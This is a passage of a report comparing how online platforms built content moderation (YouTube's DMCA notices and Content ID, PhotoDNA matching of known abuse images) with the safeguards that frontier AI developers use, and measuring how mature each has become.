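# How long online platforms took to build working content rules, and what that implies for frontier AI

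## Content rules on platforms and in AI models, and how to measure their maturity

Content moderation is deciding which material an online service will show, limit or remove, and what happens to people who break its rules. It is about as old as computer networks, and network administrators and volunteers did it at first. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* (2023), say the shift to central control began around 2004, when social media companies started writing content rules at headquarters and enforcing them with growing help from software. The industry calls the staff and systems that do this trust and safety.

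A platform is a service that hosts or spreads material made by its users, such as YouTube, Facebook or X. A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on generative models. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. The companies that build them also write and enforce content rules, though they began much later than the platforms. How much they can learn from the platforms' experience depends partly on what each kind of company moderates.

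### A posted file and an answer that does not exist yet

By the time a moderator deals with a pirated film on YouTube, the film is a file with an uploader, a posting time and an address. Other people can watch it and complain about it, and if the moderator deletes it by mistake, YouTube can restore it. By contrast, when someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, there are no instructions to remove yet. The model writes its reply only after the request arrives, usually for one person, and may write a different reply to the same request next time.

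In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) compared generative AI and social media on twenty-one features and found that they share twelve. Two of the nine differences bear directly on content rules. First, an AI company mostly acts before the user sees anything, while a platform mostly acts after a post has gone up. A yes-or-no table overstates this difference, since a platform that checks files at upload also acts before anyone else sees them. Second, moderation is harder to notice in a chatbot. A user can see that a post has vanished, but a chatbot usually returns some reply, which may not show that the developer trained the model away from a different one.

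Appel concludes that, for regulation, these are mostly differences of degree. That seems right for disputes over content rules. Facebook faced accusations of anti-conservative bias almost a decade before Google's Gemini model faced them in early 2024 for producing images of racially diverse Nazis. The conclusion seems less right for the tools used to enforce the rules, because one of the platforms' most useful techniques works only on material that already exists.

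When somebody posts an AI model's output on a platform, the platform has to decide what to do with it, as with any other file. Meta puts "AI info" labels on AI-manipulated media, and the publishing site Medium requires writers to label text they wrote with AI assistance, according to *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part IV*, by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge.

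### Where each company can act

A platform can act at five main points. At upload, software can check a file and block it before it appears. In ranking, the platform can push a post down the feed so that few people see it. Users rarely notice this. When a user, a rights holder or a specialist organisation reports an item the software missed, the platform can review it. It can then remove the item and, finally, ban the account that posted it. Removing material after a complaint, often in return for protection from liability, is called notice and takedown.

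Complaints are useful but open to abuse. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires platforms to give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", independent bodies with proven expertise in spotting illegal content. It also requires them, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

The developer of a generative model has five points too, and they start much earlier. One is the training data, the text or images from which the model learns. In an extreme example from June 2022, the developer and YouTuber Yannick Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on text from the far-right message board 4chan. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, called it "effectively a hate generation engine".

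Developers can also shape the model in further training. OpenAI had human moderators train ChatGPT to avoid hateful language. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's misuse team works with the staff who fine-tune Claude. When tests find harmful outputs, the two groups can adjust the reward models, which score replies during training. The misuse team also took advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond with care to people who mention self-harm rather than refuse to discuss the subject.

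A request filter checks what the user types. The image generator Midjourney for a while blocked prompts containing any word on a list, which included many terms for the human reproductive system, such as "cervix". Anthropic can intervene more subtly if its software detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, by adding instructions that steer the reply to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words. An output filter checks the reply and can withhold it. Account bans work much as they do on platforms. OpenAI's usage policy allows it to suspend users who try to generate violent content, malware or fraud.

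AI companies call the whole set of measures safeguards. The list does not include complaints, because a stranger can report an abusive post, but the only person who sees a harmful AI output is often the one who asked for it. An AI company therefore has to look for misuse in its own records. Anthropic uses software that summarizes individual interactions and then reads the summaries together, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, shows up only across many requests. The company also monitors hacker forums and social media for people discussing ways to misuse its models.

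Much of this depends on the developer running the model on computers that it controls. If the developer releases open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download and run, whoever runs the files can leave out the filters and the bans. The developer still has influence over the training data and the training. The site that hosts the files can also restrict access to them. After users of one such site, Hugging Face, protested against GPT-4chan, the company blocked the download but left up the model's page, including its documentation and the argument about the model. By August 2022 it had published content guidelines for such cases. Some members of the site called the block censorship, much as social media users do when a platform removes a post.

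### Matching and classifying

Platforms and AI companies use the same two techniques to find forbidden material, and the difference between the techniques matters for the cases that follow.

Fingerprint matching compares a file with a list of known files. Software turns each file into a short code, called a hash, that stays nearly the same when the file changes slightly. Suppose a list of forbidden photographs contains the code 10110010. (Real codes are much longer.) If someone uploads a slightly compressed copy, the software might compute 10110011, which differs by one digit, and report a match. A new photograph of the same scene from another angle might produce 01001110, which differs by six digits, so the software lets it through. The software does not identify what either picture shows. Anthropic uses this method on images that users upload to its products, checking their hashes against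 databases of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Matching therefore works only on items that somebody has already found, judged and added to the list by their code. It makes few errors when the list is good, and many companies can share the same list. But a picture that a model has just made won't be on any list unless it closely reproduces an existing work.

A classifier is a program that estimates whether new material falls into a forbidden category. It works from examples or a description of the category, so it doesn't need a list of known items. For example, a company might block chatbot requests that score above 0.8 for fraud. If someone asks for an email that pretends to come from a bank and requests a password, the classifier might score the request 0.93, and the company would block it. But a lecturer's request for a sample email for a class on fraud may well score 0.85 and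 be blocked too. Raising the limit enough to allow the lecturer's request would also allow some requests from fraudsters.

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attempts at fraud, a classifier that catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will catch 95 frauds and flag 999 innocent requests. More than nine in ten of its alarms will be false. Anthropic names this as one of its engineering problems, because its classifiers, which are specially prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude, must handle trillions of tokens (fragments of text) while limiting both computing cost and the number of harmless requests they block.

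Human reviewers can catch some of these mistakes, and platforms generally combine human and automated review. Differences in language and place cause other mistakes. Trust and safety practitioners interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) warned that moderation software must handle many languages, local culture and coded slurs that outsiders miss. A classifier that performs well on American English can fail elsewhere without anyone at headquarters noticing.

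### Section 230

American platforms have had wide freedom to choose how strictly they moderate, largely because of Section 230 of the Communications Act, enacted in February 1996. Courts may not treat a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can sue its author but generally not Facebook. Platforms are also not liable for removing, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material.

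Section 230's protection excludes federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and, since 2018, certain claims over sex trafficking. Copyright has its own safe harbour, which shields a service from liability for users' material if the service meets set conditions. Section 230 also does not cover what a service creates itself, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information. It is therefore doubtful that the section protects a chatbot's own words, and Public Knowledge holds that it generally does not protect generative AI.

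### Seven milestones

To compare how a platform handles pirated video with how an AI company handles requests about weapons, we need events that can happen at both, and this report uses seven.

| Milestone | The event that sets its date |
|---|---|
| Abuse at scale | Evidence appears that the misuse is widespread and goes beyond single incidents |
| Written rule | The company publishes a rule that covers the misuse |
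| Automated tool | Software that finds or blocks the misuse goes into regular use |
| Appeal | People whose material, request or account the company acted against can ask for a second decision |
| Published figures | The company begins to publish regular numbers on the misuse and its response |
| Independent check | Outsiders with real access test the company's account of itself |
| Enforced legal duty | A regulator or court first applies a binding duty to a company |

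This report gives these dates, where they exist, for each of the eight cases, four from platforms and four from generative AI. A case may reach the milestones in a different order or never reach some of them.

The dates come from public information, which biases them late. A company may well have had a working rule long before it published one, but outsiders can seldom date it. Badiei et al. describe how platforms kept their internal rules largely confidential for years, partly to protect staff from threats and partly to avoid teaching abusers how to get round them. Outsiders learned what they knew mainly from journalists, advocates and scholars. Badiei et al. count a 2018 conference, Content Moderation at Scale, as a major milestone because trust and safety staff there voluntarily shared facts and data about their work in public.

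A rise in removals can mean more abuse or better detection, so removal counts are hard to interpret on their own. Platforms can avoid this problem by measuring prevalence, the share of all views that go to material that breaks the rules. Chatbots have no settled equivalent, though Gahntz suggested in 2023 that AI companies might report how often they reject prompts and why. Appeals are also hard to adapt to chatbots, because a user who does not know that moderation shaped a reply has nothing definite to appeal against.

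Legal duty counts from the first enforcement because a law can go unenforced for years after it passes. An independent check has its own entry because a company's figures are self-reported.

A service that has passed all seven has mature moderation machinery, but abuse may still be common. After more than a decade of argument over platform moderation, Gahntz judged that "it is still awful". Abusers change their methods once a tool starts to catch them, and a platform's moderation can be much further along in one language than in another. Badiei and her co-authors cite research showing that both human and automated moderation lag substantially in languages other than English.

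### The industry's own scale

The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an association of technology companies, drew up 35 good practices and a five-level scale for rating the maturity of each, both described in the World Economic Forum's *Digital Safety Risk Assessment in Action* (2023). At the lowest level, "ad hoc", a company carries out a practice incompletely, informally or inconsistently. At the "repeatable" level, it carries out the practice without standardised processes. At the "defined" level, it has documented processes, and at the "managed" level it also reviews them regularly. At the "optimized" level, the practice promotes trust and safety in every aspect and the company keeps improving it.

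Ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter, rated themselves in 2022. They scored relatively well on core work such as writing content policies, building enforcement systems and notifying users whose content they had acted against. They scored lowest on involving outsiders, and the least mature practice was support for academic and other researchers. This pattern suggests that companies build rules and tools before they let outsiders check them, though self-ratings are weak evidence. The scale had no objective criteria for each practice, and DTSP published only combined, anonymous results. In *Tech Firms Take First Step Toward Self-Regulation on Trust & Safety*, Morar (2022) objected that readers could neither compare the companies nor test the findings, and called outside assessments the "bare minimum" for DTSP to gain further legitimacy beyond its members.

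The TSPA, the field's professional association, uses a simpler scale for how far companies build safety into product design: informal, repeatable and mature. DTSP's framework has since become an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). It is meant for a company's internal use and does not cover public reporting. A trust and safety manager deciding which practice to fix next will get more from it than from seven dates. People outside the company cannot see the ratings, so to work out how long a safeguard took to arrive, they have to rely on what the company, its critics and the courts have made public.

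## Copyright on YouTube: from takedown notices to Content ID

When YouTube launched in 2005, Congress had already written the procedure that film studios and record labels would use to complain about it, in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 512 offers a safe harbour to four kinds of online service: those that carry traffic, as cable companies do; those that keep temporary copies of it; those that store users' material, as YouTube does; and those that link to material, as search engines do.

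### The notice procedure

Suppose a television network finds an episode of its comedy on a video site. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the network starts by sending the site a signed notice. The notice must identify the show, give enough information to find the video (usually its web address) and state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have permission to act for the copyright owner.

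The site must then remove the video "expeditiously" and promptly tell the uploader. The law sets no fixed deadline, though larger services generally have to move faster than smaller ones. If the uploader thinks the network has made a mistake, she can send a counter-notice that gives her name, address and telephone number, accepts the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and declares under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was an error. The site forwards this to the network and must restore the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the network reports that it has sued her.

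The uploader takes the greater risk. She must swear that she believes the removal was wrong, while the network swears only that it is authorized to act for the owner. Anyone who knowingly lies about infringement can owe the other side damages and legal costs. Even if the uploader is plainly in the right, her video stays down for at least two weeks, and by then a clip about the week's news may have lost most of its value.

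The site must also have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers", a term that Congress did not define. YouTube chose a three-strikes rule. The site does not have to search its own service for pirated material, but it must act if it learns of a particular infringement some other way, for instance from a "red flag" that makes the infringement obvious. It also may not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The law does not force a site to answer notices, but one that ignores them loses the safe harbour and risks liability in court.

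### A hundred thousand videos in one notice

On 2 February 2007 the media company Viacom, which owned MTV, Comedy Central and Paramount Pictures, used this procedure against about 100,000 YouTube videos in a single notice. It had spent several months gathering their details. YouTube had removed virtually all the videos by the next business day, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York noted in *Viacom International, Inc. et al v. Youtube, Inc. et al* (2010). Less than six weeks after sending the notice, Viacom sued YouTube and its new owner, Google, for at least $1 billion.

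In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2007), Viacom said it had counted more than 150,000 unauthorised clips on YouTube, with 1.5 billion views in total. It said that when YouTube took a clip down, the same video often stayed available because another user had also uploaded it, or it came back "within hours of its removal". Users could also hide videos from YouTube's search and still share them, so Viacom could not find those copies. Chad Hurley, YouTube's chief executive, had told the *New York Times* that the company would use filtering technology to identify copyrighted videos, but Viacom alleged that YouTube would do this only for owners who first granted it a licence.

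This is one litigant's version, but the court accepted the central point, that YouTube removed only the clips identified in a notice and left up other copies of the same work. Judge Louis Stanton found that practice lawful. He reasoned that if a notice could demand "all works by Gershwin", YouTube would have to search its site for them, which Congress had said it need not do. He accepted that a jury could find that YouTube knew in general about the infringement and even welcomed it, but he read the law to mean that only knowledge of particular items counted. He cited the 100,000 videos as evidence that the notice system worked efficiently.

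The case went on for almost four more years. Publishers Weekly reported that an appeals court reversed the ruling in April 2012 because a reasonable jury could find that YouTube knew of specific infringements. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013. According to the law firm Steptoe, he again pointed to Viacom's mass notice and YouTube's quick response. The companies settled in March 2014 on undisclosed terms. *Google, Viacom Settle Suit Regarding YouTube* (Weiss, 2014) reported that no money changed hands.

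Stanton was right that YouTube removed the clips quickly after the notice, but Viacom had spent months finding them while people kept watching them. The law left the search to the copyright owner, who had to repeat it for every new copy. The search also got harder as YouTube grew. Users were uploading over 24 hours of video a minute at the time of the 2010 ruling, and more than 500 hours a minute by 2021, according to YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021). That is over 720,000 hours a day. Watching all of it once would take more than 90,000 people working eight hours each, and they still would not know which uploaders had a licence. In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress had intended in section 512 was "askew" (quoted in Wloemert et al., 2024).

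### How Content ID works

YouTube had begun to automate the search for infringing videos before Viacom sued. It licensed fingerprinting technology from Audible Magic in 2006, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated tools for analysing media. It introduced its own matching tool in June 2007, according to BetaNews' *Viacom and YouTube*, a timeline of the dispute. In October Google announced a public trial under the name YouTube Video Identification, which later became Content ID. The tool was introduced about two years after the site's launch and a few months after the lawsuit. The lawsuit may well have sped up its development, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because YouTube had licensed Audible Magic's technology the year before.

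Needle (2007) reported in *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?* that the trial version also took a hash of every video YouTube removed for infringement and blocked anyone from uploading that exact file again. This dealt with part of Viacom's complaint, but trimming a second off a film produced a different file whose hash no longer matched.

Fingerprints are harder to evade. A rights holder gives YouTube a reference file, such as a song or an episode, and the software makes a claim when part of an upload matches the file's fingerprint. *Do You See What I See?* describes how a similar open-source tool, Echoprint, fingerprints music by the relative timing of sounds that resemble beats. If a song has beats at 10.0, 10.5 and 11.3 seconds, the gaps between them are 0.5 and 0.8 seconds. In a pirated clip that starts ten seconds into the song, the beats fall at 0.0, 0.5 and 1.3 seconds,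 but the gaps are the same, so the software can still find the song. Two different recordings are unlikely to share a long run of such gaps.

The rights holder decides in advance what should happen after a match. It can block the video everywhere or in certain countries, leave it up and track its viewing figures, or take the advertising revenue. If someone posts a wedding video with forty seconds of a hit song in it, and the record label has chosen to take the revenue, the video stays online, the label collects money from any advertisements, and the uploader gets no strike.

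Rights holders usually choose to take revenue from infringing uploads, and did so in over 90% of claims in 2025. Total payments had passed $9 billion by December 2022, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, and $12 billion by December 2024. These payments probably did more than any court ruling to make the arrangement last, because they gave studios and labels a reason to want some infringing uploads to stay up. Platforms cannot make a similar bargain over most of the other material they forbid.

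A match shows that two recordings are the same, but not whether the uploader has a licence or whether the use is lawful without one. American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted work for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching, and courts weigh several factors, including how much of the work someone used and how the use affects its market. A film critic's review and a pirated upload can contain the same two minutes of film. Google acknowledged at the 2007 launch that "no technology can tell legal from infringing material" without help from copyright owners. Like any matching tool, Content ID would also do little about a new AI-generated image of a copyrighted character.

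### Disputing a claim

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can contest it in up to three rounds, which YouTube describes in its help pages *Dispute a Content ID claim* and *Appeal a Content ID claim*.

| Round | Time for the claimant to respond | If the claimant does nothing | If the claimant insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | 30 days | The claim expires | The claim stays, or the claimant files a legal removal request |
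| Appeal | 7 days | The claim expires | The claimant must file a legal removal request to keep the video down |
| Counter-notice under section 512 | 10 to 14 business days | YouTube restores the video | The claimant must sue |

A valid removal request takes the video off YouTube and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The claimant can file one in response to the uploader's initial dispute, so even that step carries some risk.

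The appeal round also used to last up to 30 days, but YouTube cut it to seven in July 2022. Tubefilter (2022) reported that uploaders of blocked videos could now skip the dispute and go straight to the appeal. This gets them a faster answer but gives up one of their two chances to persuade the claimant. An uploader who goes through every round can wait nearly eight weeks if the claimant uses all the time allowed.

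If the uploader disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds all the advertising revenue the video earns while the claimant reviews the dispute, according to YouTube's *Monetisation during Content ID disputes*. After a later dispute, the claimant keeps what the video earned before it.

Oddly, the claimant judges the first two rounds of the procedure. YouTube says it does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine whether an exception such as fair use applies. That is partly reasonable, since the company does not have the contracts. But under this arrangement an uploader can go through a dispute and an appeal without anyone neutral looking at the video. Some creators complain in public instead. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied videos in which YouTubers challenge the claims against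 them and criticise the system.

### What 2.5 billion claims show

YouTube published no regular figures on Content ID until 6 December 2021, fourteen years after the 2007 trial. Until then, outsiders could argue about the system's mistakes but had little idea of its size. *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) announced the company's first copyright transparency report, which recorded 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of that year.

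YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The figures come from YouTube's latest report, as cited in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, an article on TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the claims (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes. That is about 8.66 million successful disputes, or 0.35% of all claims.

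The low dispute rate that YouTube cites doesn't show that Content ID is right more than 99% of the time, because it reflects only the people who objected. The same published figures fit very different error rates, depending on how many wronged uploaders filed disputes. Suppose that every successful dispute exposed a real mistake. If one in ten wronged uploaders disputed, Content ID made about 87 million mistakes in 2025, or 3.5% of claims. If only one in a hundred did, it made 866 million mistakes, or 35%.

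Uploaders have good reasons not to dispute claims. Most claims leave the video online, so the couple with the wedding video would notice no loss. People who earn money from their channels have more to gain from a dispute, but also more to lose from a strike. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2022) cites Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's study *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* for the view that uploaders may be unwilling to complain to YouTube. The 2025 figures fit this. Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's ordinary web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of that gap reflects worse claims, since YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the web form requests to be likely false assertions of ownership. Uploaders are probably also more willing to contest a claim when their video has been removed.

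But the success rate may overstate how often disputed claims were wrong, because Google counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer in time. A record label with a valid claim on a video that few people have watched may not think it worth a reply. So 8.66 million is an imperfect count of errors even among disputed claims.

Courts could provide a better measure, but they hear almost none of these cases. In 2025, 10,698 claims, about one for every 1,200 disputes, reached the stage at which a rights holder had to sue or let the video return. Fewer than 1% of those claims led to a lawsuit.

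When the first report came out, Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took it as proof that "overblocking is real". The numbers support that conclusion, since even a fraction of a percent of claims is millions of videos a year. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that the true number of false positives is probably even higher than the disputes suggest, especially because automatic filters cannot meaningfully take copyright exceptions into account.

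### Tests from outside

Measuring how often Content ID makes mistakes requires testing it on videos whose correct treatment is already known. The music professor Ulrich Kaiser did this on a small scale in 2018. He had posted a video with old recordings playing in the background, and within three minutes he received a claim on a performance that was in the public domain under German law. When he contested it, YouTube quickly restored the video. He then opened a test account and uploaded more copyright-free recordings, including works by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, and kept receiving claims, as he described in TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*.

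Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert report a later, much larger test in *Out of Tune?*, a 2025 conference abstract. They uploaded several thousand videos in private mode. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged.

These rates and the 0.35% rate of successful disputes are shares of different things. If the researchers upload 1,000 clips that infringe nobody's rights and Content ID flags 450, the over-enforcement rate is 45%, but that doesn't mean 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong. The researchers chose their clips to test the system, while ordinary users also upload many videos that resemble nothing in the reference files, which Content ID wouldn't normally flag. The test does show that the system can fail often on the kind of material where its decisions matter. Content ID also misses infringing material, and piracy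 continues. AdExchanger's *Why Advertisers Can't Figure Out If They're Monetizing Illicit Content On YouTube* describes how the advertising research firm Adalytics has since found accounts that get films and live sport past the system.

Bechtold and his co-authors attribute the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", people who claim rights they do not have, and the wider imbalance mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID. They call the fingerprinting advanced and do not blame it. Major record labels use Content ID more effectively than independent ones and get better enforcement. The system also fails to account for differences in copyright law between countries, which was the professor's problem too.

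Access to Content ID is narrow. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders could use it and 4,454 did. Those 4,454 accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, averaging about 560,000 claims each. Another 295,531 rights holders had to use the web form and find each copy themselves, much as Viacom did. Another 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool, a simpler program that looks for copies of a channel's own videos.

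YouTube defends the restriction by pointing to the damage that one bad reference file can do. In an example quoted in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, a news channel uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover as its own, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's. The company has a point, since attempted abuse of the open web form in 2025 ran at more than ten times the rate of its other removal tools. Opening Content ID to everyone would help trolls as well as independent musicians. But Bechtold and his colleagues found trolls operating under the present rules, so vetting has not kept them out.

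Their audit is the closest thing to an independent check in this case, and it came about eighteen years after Content ID launched. The researchers could test the system by uploading videos, but those tests don't show how claimants handle real disputes or which of the 2.5 billion claims were wrong.

### Five billion requests to a search engine

While YouTube built a private system on top of section 512, Google Search kept using the notice procedure. Search engines qualify for the safe harbour if they remove links to infringing material that rights holders report. Fifteen years ago Google handled 250,000 such notices in a year. In 2025 it processed more than five billion removal requests, or about 14 million links a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*.

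Senders use software to produce notices in these numbers. Link-Busters, a firm that works for major book publishers, alone reported more than 3.2 billion links, mostly to "shadow libraries" that offer pirated books. Google probably uses software to decide on most of them. It removed 54% of the reported links from its results and took no action on about 3%, which tend to include obvious mistakes such as Wikipedia pages, newspaper articles and government websites. Another 8% were repeats.

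The remaining 35%, more than 1.7 billion links, were not in Google's search index. Pirate sites keep moving to new addresses, and the publishers' software reports some of these before Google has found them, or guesses them in advance. Google puts the addresses on a list so that they never appear in its search results. In 1998 Congress had imagined a copyright owner finding an infringing file and writing to the service that hosts it. The procedure has survived the growth in volume, but software now both reports and blocks pages, including some that may not exist yet, with hardly any human judgement. The number of requests now reflects the senders' software more than the amount of piracy.

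### Cox v. Sony

Copyright owners could also demand that internet providers cut off customers who kept pirating. Cox Communications, an American provider, carries its subscribers' traffic but stores no videos for them, so it had no files to remove. To keep its safe harbour, it mainly had to close the accounts of repeat infringers. A monitoring company sent Cox over 160,000 notices linking subscribers to suspected infringement such as illegal file sharing, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox issued warnings and suspended some customers. Music companies said this was far too little and sued.

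In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion for more than 10,000 works. Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* recounts that an appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding too. It held that Cox had neither induced its customers to infringe nor provided a service tailored to infringement, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider does not become liable "merely for failing to terminate Internet service to infringing accounts" (quoted in Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately.

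The decision gives services less reason to seek section 512's safe harbour, because they now face less liability for knowing about infringement and failing to stop it. Under this rule Viacom would have lost one of its main arguments in 2007, though it also accused YouTube of inducing infringement and of infringing directly. The law firm Perkins Coie, in its client note *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most services to keep following the notice procedure as an extra layer of protection. YouTube also has a revenue-sharing arrangement with rights holders that does not depend on the threat of a lawsuit.

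In Europe, by contrast, Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms like YouTube generally liable for infringing uploads unless they comply with certain duties, as Kluwer Copyright Blog explains. The American digital rights group EFF warns against laws that require filters, partly because they would secure YouTube's dominance. A competitor would have to match YouTube's payments to rights holders and build a comparable system. YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools.

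## Shared lists of known images: child abuse and terrorism

Content ID works because studios and record labels supply the reference files and earn money from the matches. Nobody has a similar financial reason to supply images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to share or possess in most countries. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that Congress established to receive tips about child abuse and pass them to the police, keeps the main American list of known images. Technology companies took years to start checking uploads against such a list.

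### The years before PhotoDNA

In 2003 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, called technology executives together and asked them to propose a way of getting child abuse images off their networks. The computer scientist Hany Farid later told a congressional committee that they did nothing for the next five years (Farid 2019, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*). In 2008 Microsoft invited him to the companies' yearly meeting to help explain why they still had no solution. He and Microsoft's researchers then built PhotoDNA, a tool that recognises copies of known images, and had it in use within a year.

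Farid concludes that the companies had the technology but lacked the will. He thinks they feared that removing these images efficiently would leave them no excuse for tolerating other abuse. He is hardly neutral, as he helped invent PhotoDNA and has campaigned for its use. But the chronology supports him, since YouTube had licensed fingerprinting technology to deal with pirated music three years before PhotoDNA existed.

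PhotoDNA spread slowly even though any online service could use it for free. On 19 May 2011 Microsoft announced that Facebook would be the first company to join its PhotoDNA programme (*500 million friends against child exploitation*, 2011). In a radio interview, WFAE's *Social Media Companies Can Block Foreign Interference With Technology It Already Has* (2017), Farid dated Facebook's use to 2010, Twitter's to 2011 and Google's to 2016. His date for Facebook is earlier than Microsoft's announcement. His date for Google probably refers to PhotoDNA alone, because Google said in 2013 that it had been tagging known abuse images with hashes since 2008. Going by Microsoft's date, Facebook, the largest social network, began matching about eight years after Ashcroft's meeting.

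### How PhotoDNA compares two pictures

PhotoDNA produces perceptual hashes, which still match after small changes to a picture. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, distinguishes these from cryptographic hashes, which find only exact copies, in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). Microsoft has never published the whole method, but Steinebach's *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) reconstructs the likely steps from papers by PhotoDNA's creators and a Microsoft presentation.

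The software first turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which discards colour and fine detail. It then divides the picture into 36 overlapping blocks, in six rows of six, each 6 by 6 pixels. In each block it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls from side to side and from top to bottom, and records the results as four numbers between 0 and 255. A dark door beside a white wall, for example, produces a high number for one of the sideways measurements. Together, the 36 blocks give a hash of 144 numbers.

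To compare two hashes, the software usually subtracts each number from its counterpart, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The result is the distance between the pictures. If someone saves a photograph at lower quality and 100 of the 144 numbers shift by 5, the squares add up to 2,500 and the distance is 50. If an unrelated photograph differs by 60 in all 144 places, its distance is 720. The service chooses a threshold and treats any pair below it as a match. With a threshold of 150, the software would match the low-quality copy but not the unrelated photograph.

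### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more different pictures that look alike. Steinebach measured this on a hard test set of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. He shrank each photograph to 400 pixels on its longer side, then compressed or cropped it and checked whether PhotoDNA still recognised it.

| Threshold | Heavily compressed copies recognised | Copies missing 9 rows and columns recognised | Copies missing 19 rows and columns recognised | Photographs that matched a different one |
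|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 85.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 250 | 100% | 98.9% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

Compression barely affects the match because the edges in the picture stay in place. Cropping moves every edge relative to the blocks, so trimming less than a twentieth of the picture's length can defeat the match. Mirroring or rotating a picture also defeated it until Microsoft released an update. Steinebach thought a threshold between 150 and 175 was a good compromise, but warned that a service checking billions of images against a longer list might need a lower one.

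Even thresholds in that range produced many errors on photographs of faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared about 200,000 celebrity portraits with one another in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA wrongly matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the pairs that looked the same to a person. At 175, it wrongly matched 32 pairs and still missed 17.8%.

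These results are hard to reconcile with the one-in-50-billion error rate that PhotoDNA's supporters usually cite. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set that rate as a design target in 2008. Farid presented it to Congress in 2019 as the expected error rate, and in 2023 the European Commission called it an estimate "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no explanation of how anyone had arrived at the number.

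Part of the gap may come from counting errors per comparison in one case and per upload in the other. Comparing 200,000 portraits with one another takes about 20 billion comparisons, and the stricter threshold produced only one error, which is fairly close to the target if the target refers to comparisons. But a service compares each upload with a whole list. NCMEC's list held 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, and at one error per 20 billion comparisons, about one portrait in 1,650 would falsely match an entry on that list. This is a rough calculation from a single error, and ordinary uploads would probably produce fewer false matches than portraits. Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% for 2024, after appeals, and relies on people to check matches. During those checks, a wrongly flagged user may have no access to their account or files.

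### A duty to report, without a duty to look

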